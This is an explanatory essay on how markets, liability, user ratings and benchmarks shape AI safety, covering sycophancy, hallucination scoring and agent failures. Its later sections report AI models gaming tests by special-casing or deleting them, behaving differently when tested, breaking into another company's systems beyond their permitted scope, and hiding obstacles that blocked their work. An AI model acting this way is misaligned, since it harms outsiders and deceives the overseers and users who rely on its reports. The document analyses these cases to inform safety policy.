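If the agency answers a million enquiries and each example costs $5, going from 100 examples to 400 costs $1,500 and saves $5,000 in accident costs. Going from 400 to 1,600 costs $6,000 and saves only $2,500. The agency spends least overall if it stops at about 460 examples, where it still bears about $4,600 in avoidable accident costs because preventing them would cost more.

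If harsher customers doubled what each accident cost the agency, b would rise to 20 cents and the agency would buy about 740 examples. Under the square-root formula, that would reduce avoidable accidents by only about a fifth. The first examples prevent the most accidents, so each further reduction costs more.

When the agencies compete, one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the provider. This supports the Amodeis' argument that business customers will pay for dependable models. But very strong competition can have the opposite effect, because it also reduces the profit an agency can gain from lower costs.

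The provider may still spend too little, even though it can charge more for a safer model. Suppose it could spend $600 on training that would save each of ten agencies $100. The training is worth doing, because the agencies would gain $1,000 in total. But if the provider can bargain for only half of each agency's gain, it would earn $500 in extra fees and lose $100 overall, so it will leave the model as it is.

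In Tsoy's model, the agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do safety training. They don't, because each bargains over its fee separately, and only after the provider has decided what to spend. Each agency also benefits from training that the others have helped to pay for. The provider invests more when agencies pay a fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the AI model than when they pay a markup on each token. A markup discourages agencies from using the AI model, which leaves less profit to share.

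More safety training by the provider doesn't always make the final product safer, because the agencies may respond by doing less of their own. The total amount of safety training rises only when the provider does more than the agencies would have done by themselves.

Tsoy also considers several competing providers. If switching between them is costly, an agency can negotiate a lower fee by threatening to leave, but the threat doesn't change how much the providers spend on safety. This result depends on the assumption that providers have no reputation of their own to lose, and Kahn's account of companies that chose Claude partly for its security suggests that they do have one.

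The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors, which become steadily rarer as the provider or the agencies add training data. It assumes that accidents cost little compared with the profit from using AI, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. It can explain why a provider might not fix an AI that gives legal advice when it shouldn't, but it doesn't show whether the provider would prevent its AI from helping someone build a weapon.

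### When buyers can't recognise quality

Even a business that would pay more for a safer model may not be able to identify one. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this problem can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $90 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $60 and costs $40. If buyers can't tell them apart and think half the models are safe, they will pay at most $80. The safe developer would lose at least $10 on each sale, so it either leaves the market or stops spending on safety. Buyers are then left with unsafe models, for which they pay at most $60, even though they would have paid enough to cover the cost of a safe model if they could identify one.

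*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has this problem. Safety teams and careful testing cost money, but customers and investors can't easily distinguish a company that does the work from one that copies its marketing. The paper cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

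Chatbots differ from Akerlof's cars in that customers use them repeatedly and can learn from experience. A law firm may learn within a month that a model often invents cases. Customers will find it much harder to learn about a failure that happens once in a million conversations, or only when somebody tries to misuse the model. The lemons problem is therefore likely to be worst for rare and serious failures.

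Developers could publish their models' weaknesses, and many already publish reports known as model cards or system cards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a company that documents a flaw reveals it to competitors, regulators and potential opponents in court, while a company that says little avoids these risks. Outsiders also can't check most of what companies disclose, so even an honest report earns limited trust.

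They propose independent certification instead, as already exists for food safety and cybersecurity. An outside body would check how a company manages risk, collect evidence of what its AI system does for people in real use, and turn the result into a mark that buyers can compare. In the example above, a trusted certificate would let the safe developer charge up to $100. The certificate would be worth buying if it cost less than $10 per sale.

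Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to rely on results from real use. They point out that most current tests examine a model before release, although its effects depend on who uses it and how, and may change over time. Some models can also recognise tests and behave differently during them. Certification based on real use would suit a hospital's diagnostic system, whose benefits and errors the hospital can count, but it would reveal less about a catastrophic failure that has never happened.

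If developers choose and pay their certifier, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Buyers would reward a mark for protecting outsiders only if they cared about outsiders, or if a law or contract required the mark.

### Why users should keep checking

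Certification would make it easier for users to check a developer. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) show why ease of checking matters in *Trust or Check?*. In their game, users and developers interact repeatedly, and trusting a developer means checking it less often. A developer makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one, for which it may be fined. Some users always adopt the product without checking, some never adopt it, and some check every time and stop using it if they find it unsafe. Others start by checking every time, then check only occasionally after a run of good results.

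Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its product, safety costs 3 each time, and the game lasts ten rounds. A user who checks abandons an unsafe product after the first round, so the developer averages a tenth as much per round from that user as it would if the user stayed. These payoffs follow from Bashir and colleagues' formulas.

| Type of user | Safe product | Unsafe product, fine of 1 | Unsafe product, fine of 4 |
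|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Always checks | 7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the small fine, the unsafe product is more profitable if enough users trust without checking. If every user is one of the two types in the table, the share who always trust must be above about 75%.

If all developers make safe products, users who check them spend time and effort without finding anything, so they do slightly worse than users who simply trust. Over time people copy whatever works best, and fewer of them check. Once too few check, a developer can profit by cutting safety, because it will keep most of its users. Users have less reason to stop checking if it takes little time and effort.

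Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: developers make unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products are widely used, or safe products are widely used. The last occurs when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check now and then. A large fine isn't enough by itself, because if nobody uses AI, a developer that pays for safety earns nothing from it.

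Users have less protection with real chatbots than in this game. Each developer in the game always makes safe products or always makes unsafe ones, whereas a real developer could win users' trust with a good model and then change it in an update. A check in the game also reveals whether the product is safe. A user who checks ten of a real chatbot's answers about tax law learns something about its accuracy on that subject, but almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger attack a power station.

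### Penalties from courts and regulators

A developer can face fines and damages even when its users are happy. These penalties are especially important for sycophancy, which users often like, and for harm to outsiders, who can't respond by cancelling a subscription. But a penalty gives the developer a financial reason to make its product safe only if the expected penalty, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, is more than safety would cost. Suppose safety would cost $3 million and a court would award $10 million against an unsafe product, but only one unsafe product in ten leads to a successful case. The expected penalty is $1 million, so on average the developer saves money by leaving the product unsafe.

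The penalty may also fall on someone other than the developer, as it did on the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Tsoy's analysis suggests that if courts held developers responsible more often, but only by moving liability from one company to another, this may achieve little. Suppose accidents cost a travel agency two cents per enquiry, and a new rule makes the AI provider pay one cent of that. The provider then raises its fee by one cent per enquiry. The agency's total costs and the provider's earnings stay the same, and neither has any more reason to prevent accidents.

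Such a rule could still help in practice. Tsoy assumes that the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's safety spending as well as the fee, and that both know what accidents will cost. But a small agency may not know how often a model gives bad legal advice, while the provider can see errors across all its customers. Making the provider pay would then put the cost on the company best able to prevent the errors.

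Adding new liability has a stronger effect than moving existing liability if safety work can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mostly acts as a tax on using AI, reducing everyone's profits and, as a result, the return on making the model safer. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in the model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to do without AI.

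Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a risk a company has documented but not fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. If a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous flattery, finds some and releases the model anyway, it has created evidence for a future plaintiff, while a developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know. A law that required every developer to run the same tests and publish the results would remove this advantage of not testing.

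## How user reactions enter training and release decisions

Users can influence how a chatbot behaves without cancelling a subscription or going to court. Developers collect users' ratings, train models to earn higher ones, and watch how people react to different versions before choosing one to release. This process can make a fault more common if users like it, even if the fault never brings in money.

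### From a rating to a different model

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a request, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

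People can't score every response a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. It learns from preference data, such as pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A common type of reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which voting websites use to rank chatbots, to score individual answers. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

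The reward model then scores answers that nobody has rated, which extends raters' preferences far beyond the cases they judged. If raters tended to choose longer answers, as voters on public websites do, the model may give longer answers higher scores on every subject, and the chatbot will learn to write more.

Developers combine several signals, so the result depends on how much weight they give each one. Suppose the baker asks about her plan for a second shop. A signal for accuracy and usefulness scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering reply at 0.6. Another signal, for user approval, scores them at 0.5 and 0.9.

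| Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once user approval gets more than a third of the weight in the reward, training favours flattery, even if the developer still gives accuracy most of the weight.

Users also influence which version a developer releases. OpenAI tests candidate models on sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to them and runs safety tests. It then A/B tests promising candidates with a small number of users, comparing versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits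 are an ambiguous sign, because sycophancy also made people more inclined to return in experiments.

This kind of selection can produce flattery even if no user's rating enters training. If a developer trains ten versions that happen to differ in how agreeable they are, and always releases the one that the most users return to, its releases will tend to be more agreeable than the average version it trained.

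Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*). A model can do well on all four and still produce false statements.

### Why a test can favour guessing

Developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests, which public leaderboards display. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores help fabrication persist, because most tests score "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

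Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts. Over 3,650 such questions, it would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers, while a model that honestly said it didn't know would earn 0 points.

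Kalai and colleagues propose that wrong answers should cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The average score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.)

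| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher can depend on how errors are scored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points. If each error loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads, with −4 per 100 questions to o4-mini's −51. If each error loses three points, the scores are −56 and −201. Under either penalty, abstaining on every question would score higher than both models, at 0.

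Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading instructions could score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite containing fabrications. They think adding a few special tests for fabrication won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard against wrong answers in a *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with the safeguard, which had the model write two answers and abstain if they disagreed. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. The other three models also answered fewer questions correctly with the safeguard, so a developer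 that selected models by accuracy would have rejected it for all four.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, and the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models were overconfident and scored below zero without the safeguard, even though each question included the rule.

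Kalai and colleagues concede that, in ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. They note that the right threshold depends on the consequences of an error, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

Fabrication originally comes from learning to predict text, not from test scores. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage of training produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. A model can't work out birthdays from patterns, as it can with spelling. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives at this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but test scoring discourages developers from training it that way.

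### The same calculation with satisfaction

Users' ratings can favour guessing even more strongly than tests do. On a test with no penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores the same as "I don't know". But in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated fabrications about 1.6 points higher than refusals, and right answers about 0.75 points higher still. If a refusal counts as 0, the average rating from answering is:

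1.6 + 0.75 × p

This is above zero even when p is zero, so a developer that trained only to maximise the average rating would never teach its model to abstain.

The calculation assumes that people rate answers immediately and that errors have no later consequences for the developer. Suppose instead that users discover a share d of the false answers, and that each discovery is as bad for the developer as losing K rating points. Abstaining is then better if (1 − p) × d × K is greater than 1.6 + 0.75 × p. If the model has an even chance of being right (p = 0.5) and users discover 30% of its errors (d = 0.3), K must exceed about 13 points.

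No later rating could carry a penalty that large, because the scale has only five points and refusals already score near the bottom. That leaves almost no room to rate a dangerous error lower than an unhelpful reply. The penalty would have to come from cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits or the developer's own judgement.

OpenAI's written rules rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Users who can't tell which answers are wrong prefer a wrong answer to none, so OpenAI can follow its own ranking only by overriding that preference.

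### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave users' approval more influence over ChatGPT, and had to reverse it within days. The update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increased it.

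*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times, describes how the company chose a version of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

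OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising New York Times findings, reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that second account is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning that proved correct.

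OpenAI's ChatGPT update reached all users on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that users complained that the model was obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

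OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second explanation, it also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

Restoring the earlier version did not necessarily remove the problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), from the same investigation, reports that one of the first signs came in March, a month before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

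### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used this feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

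Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. Users protested again, and thousands of messages about GPT-4o came in during Altman's appearance on a live podcast. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer API, where the model was still available. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

The 0.1% probably understates how many people would have liked the old model. The percentage appears to cover all users, but OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. The protesters wanted a version that OpenAI had considered more balanced than the April update, which it had withdrawn long before. Their reasons included the model's usefulness for creative work as well as its warmth.

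### Which view the case supports

The case most strongly supports the view that customers reward failures that please them. Users' ratings helped train the flattering model, and OpenAI released it despite its own testers' doubts because users preferred it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI put immediate satisfaction ahead of possible harm. That is a fair description of the launch decision, although OpenAI says the flattery itself was an unintended result of combining several changes.

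Users also helped get the update withdrawn, which fits the view that customers demand dependable work. Their complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test, because a model's average rating can rise while a large minority comes to dislike it. People may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies. But a subtler update might have earned the same ratings without being withdrawn.

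The case is weaker evidence about harm to outsiders. OpenAI's checks could block a launch over malicious use but not over sycophancy. One might expect the reverse if developers neglected harm to outsiders because customers don't pay for its prevention. This doesn't show that the checks on malicious use were good enough, but the company had them for some reason other than users' ratings.

### Models trained to win an audience

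OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case can't isolate the effect of training on approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested that effect with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message.

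They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for deception and other harmful content. The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's percentage share of the audience's choices minus 50, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Type of falsehood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
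| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. One model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

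The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to about 49. That is a large change, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's rise in misrepresented products amounts to about three extra sales pitches in a thousand, which could easily be due to chance. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs, so those pairs don't show what any one model gained and lost.

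Llama's posts became more truthful as they became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Misrepresentation of products and populist rhetoric again increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. Participants compared sales pitches from the trained and original versions of Llama, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but doesn't show that people liked the false claims in them. The simulated audience also couldn't look anything up or regret a purchase, the same assumption that makes guessing the better strategy in the calculation with satisfaction.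 El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications they recognize.

These models were persuading an audience on somebody else's behalf, so the result is also relevant to outsiders. If a shop bought such a model, the model's false claims would increase the shop's sales but harm its customers. The shop would have no reason to complain to the developer unless those customers found out.

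Developers can still refuse to sell this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job because it forbids such training on election content. El and Zou found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Reducing flattery that users like

Some developers try to reduce failures that please users, even without pressure from users' ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such effort. From a sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

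The grader found Claude sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where Claude had also heard only one side of the story.

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave it a large amount of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for how Claude should behave. The reward came from these grades, so users' approval played no part in this step.

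Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had used such feedback as a reward in training, but Anthropic used it here to find difficult test cases, so a thumbs-up for flattery could not train the model to flatter.

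Anthropic doesn't claim that the artificial conversations caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. The grader was itself a version of Claude, so it might share some of the faults it was used to detect. Choosing conversations where older models failed can also make a newer model look better than it is. If two models fail equally often but in different conversations, a test built from one model's failures will favour the other.

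OpenAI made a similar choice about fabrication when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though the model abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and was therefore two points less accurate than o4-mini. A developer that cared only about accuracy on this test would have trained the model to guess instead of abstaining.

These examples show that developers don't simply maximise approval or accuracy, but not that restraint is good for business. Anthropic didn't report whether people who received franker advice rated it lower or returned less often. If they did, Anthropic may have lost little, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. A company that depends on people coming back every day to talk about their relationships would lose more.

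## Can users see the failures that matter most for safety?

Developers sometimes reduce faults that users like, but users' reactions still strongly influence training and sales. How much this influence helps safety depends on whether the faults users punish are also the ones that can do the most harm. Users encounter fabrication, refusal, sycophancy, verbosity and forgetting in everyday conversations. Safety researchers also worry about failures that few users see, such as an agent that breaks into another company's computers or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

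### What makes a failure safety-critical

A failure is safety-critical if it can cause severe or irreversible harm to the user or anyone else. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" when a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A chatbot that kills one patient by recommending a fatal dose falls far below that threshold, but a death is severe by any ordinary standard, so a test for everyday products has to count the failure as safety-critical.

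How a developer supplies a model partly determines whether anyone can undo the harm. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. It can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the files. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for postponing such a model in 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice.

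It also matters who bears the harm, because users have more reason to complain about their own losses than about a stranger's.

Finally, some faults become more dangerous as models improve. Better models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a more skilled agent that ignores its limits can get past more security controls. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A chatbot that could only write text would do much less damage by ignoring its limits.

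The table applies these questions to the five everyday failures and four others. It also includes the refusal of a dangerous request, which isn't a failure but often loses a developer approval as if it were one. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the market penalty for most of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Can the user see it? | Who bears the harm? | Likely market penalty | Importance for safety |
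|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Sometimes, mostly in familiar subjects | The user and anyone relying on the user's work | Mild, unless the user discovers a costly error | Medium; high in fields such as medicine |
| Needless refusal | Yes, at once | The user | Low ratings and some abandoned conversations | Low, except in emergencies |
| Sycophancy | Often not | The user and people close to them | Small; often a reward instead | Medium; high for people in crisis |
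| Verbosity | Yes | The user | Small; sometimes a reward instead | Low |
| Forgetting | Yes, if the user remembers | The user; others if an agent forgets a limit | Complaints, with unknown effects on sales | Low in conversation, higher for agents |
| Deceiving the user about work done | Only if they check the work | The user and the user's customers | Possibly large, but only after discovery | High |
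| Exceeding authorised access | Sometimes, on the user's own systems | Often outsiders | Large if a business customer suffers, otherwise small | High |
| Helping with serious misuse | Yes, but the user wanted it | Outsiders | None from that user | Very high |
| Behaving differently when tested | No | Potentially anyone | None until somebody exposes it | Very high |
| Refusing a dangerous request | Yes, at once | Nobody, if the refusal is correct | Low ratings | Protects outsiders |

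### Where penalties and dangers diverge

If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the user sees the refusal at once, but the people it protects never hear about it. Users' feedback on this safeguard therefore comes almost entirely from people it has inconvenienced. If the chatbot helps, the user is satisfied. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analysed, ethical refusals of requests flagged as harmful lost about four times as often as they won.

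Developers can answer some of that feedback safely. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes work to refuse less often by complying in ways that do no harm. But developers can't tell from the feedback when a model has become too willing to help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its November 2026 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into fulfilling forbidden requests. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, and Mowshowitz thinks this partly solved the problem. A person whose jailbreak worked had no reason to report it, but a security engineer with a legitimate question might well complain about the stricter rules.

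Needless refusals and padded answers annoy people far more than they endanger anyone. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 complaints: 500 about needless refusals, 490 about padding or forgetting, and ten about an agent that falsely reported finishing its work. If the developer divided ten engineers' time in proportion to the complaints, they would spend half a day a week between them on the false reports.

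Fabrication and forgetting are only partly visible to users, who complain about them mostly when they already knew the correct information. Sycophancy is harder to notice because it can earn users' trust while weakening their judgement.

When an AI model gains unauthorised access to a system, the people harmed often aren't its developer's customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune reported that one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI responded by isolating its testing environments more strictly to keep models from escaping. An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber lost nothing in the breach and had little personal reason to cancel.

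Demand for OpenAI's products seems to have stayed strong. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. A company that turns away new subscribers isn't facing much of a consumer boycott, but this doesn't prove that the breach drove no customers away. A popular new model could have hidden the loss, and some businesses may have moved sensitive work elsewhere without announcing it.

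### What paying customers can catch

Agents are the best case for relying on the market, because their work leaves evidence that users can check. For instance, someone who asks an agent to write a program can run it and see whether it works.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on the tests that programmers use to check code, in a way they could detect. These tests are short programs that compare a result with the expected one. Suppose a baker's till has to add 20% tax to every price, and a test checks that £100 becomes £120. A correct program multiplies the price by 1.2. A special-cased program returns £120 whenever the price is £100, so it passes the test but charges the wrong amount for every other price.

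Anthropic noticed this behaviour before the release and described it in the model's system card. Claude usually tried several general solutions first, then resorted to special-casing when those failed or when the tests contradicted each other. Sometimes it altered the tests themselves. Programmers then ran into it in their own projects and complained.

In May 2025 Anthropic advertised Claude 4 as less prone to such shortcuts. In the new system card, Anthropic (2025) listed them among the specific risks it had evaluated, calling them reward hacking, which means earning a reward by satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. It also acknowledged the tendency in Sonnet 3.7. Taucher (2025), who had spent years answering programmers' questions on an OpenAI forum, quoted this admission on another forum and recommended reading system cards before asking basic questions about a model.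 At least some professional customers therefore look for such faults in the developer's documents as well as in their own code.

This case supports the Amodeis' argument that customers and safety researchers want some of the same repairs. A model that games a test in a baker's till program could, if more capable, game the tests meant to show whether it is safe. But the order of events supports the argument less, because Anthropic found the fault without customers' help, released the model anyway, and had its own reasons to reduce reward hacking later. The complaints may have made the repair more urgent, but the documents don't show that they caused it.

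Customers also depend on the developer to tell them how much a model has improved. Anthropic later corrected figures in the Claude 4 system card for a test made up of impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. A programmer who noticed less cheating could not have told from a few projects that the published figures were wrong.

Anthropic had not eliminated the problem a year later. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. Both rates were lower than for any previous Claude model. Researchers designed these problems to elicit cheating, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. The summary also mentions deleted tests, invented input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted. A programmer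 who reads the changes will probably spot a missing test, but may not check a citation.

OpenAI also expects customers to value restraint. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told customers they could trust the model's judgement with more of their work. As evidence, it cited a new evaluation, based on the Hugging Face breach, that measures whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Companies rarely advertise an improvement they think buyers will ignore, so this is good evidence that staying within limits has commercial value.

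Still, customers can reward only the improvements they hear about or experience. The next two models in the line got worse in ways that are harder to see.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Suppose the baker asks an agent to total a year's sales for her tax return, and the file for March is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven months and reports that the job is done, without mentioning the missing file. The total looks plausible, so she submits it.

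OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". On the day the card came out, Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026) relayed a headline that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and advised programmers to run the tests themselves. Owen noted that the headline didn't identify the model used for comparison, so "twice as likely" is hard to interpret. But the episode shows that customers can learn about faults they would have missed in their own work, provided the developer tests for them and publishes the results.

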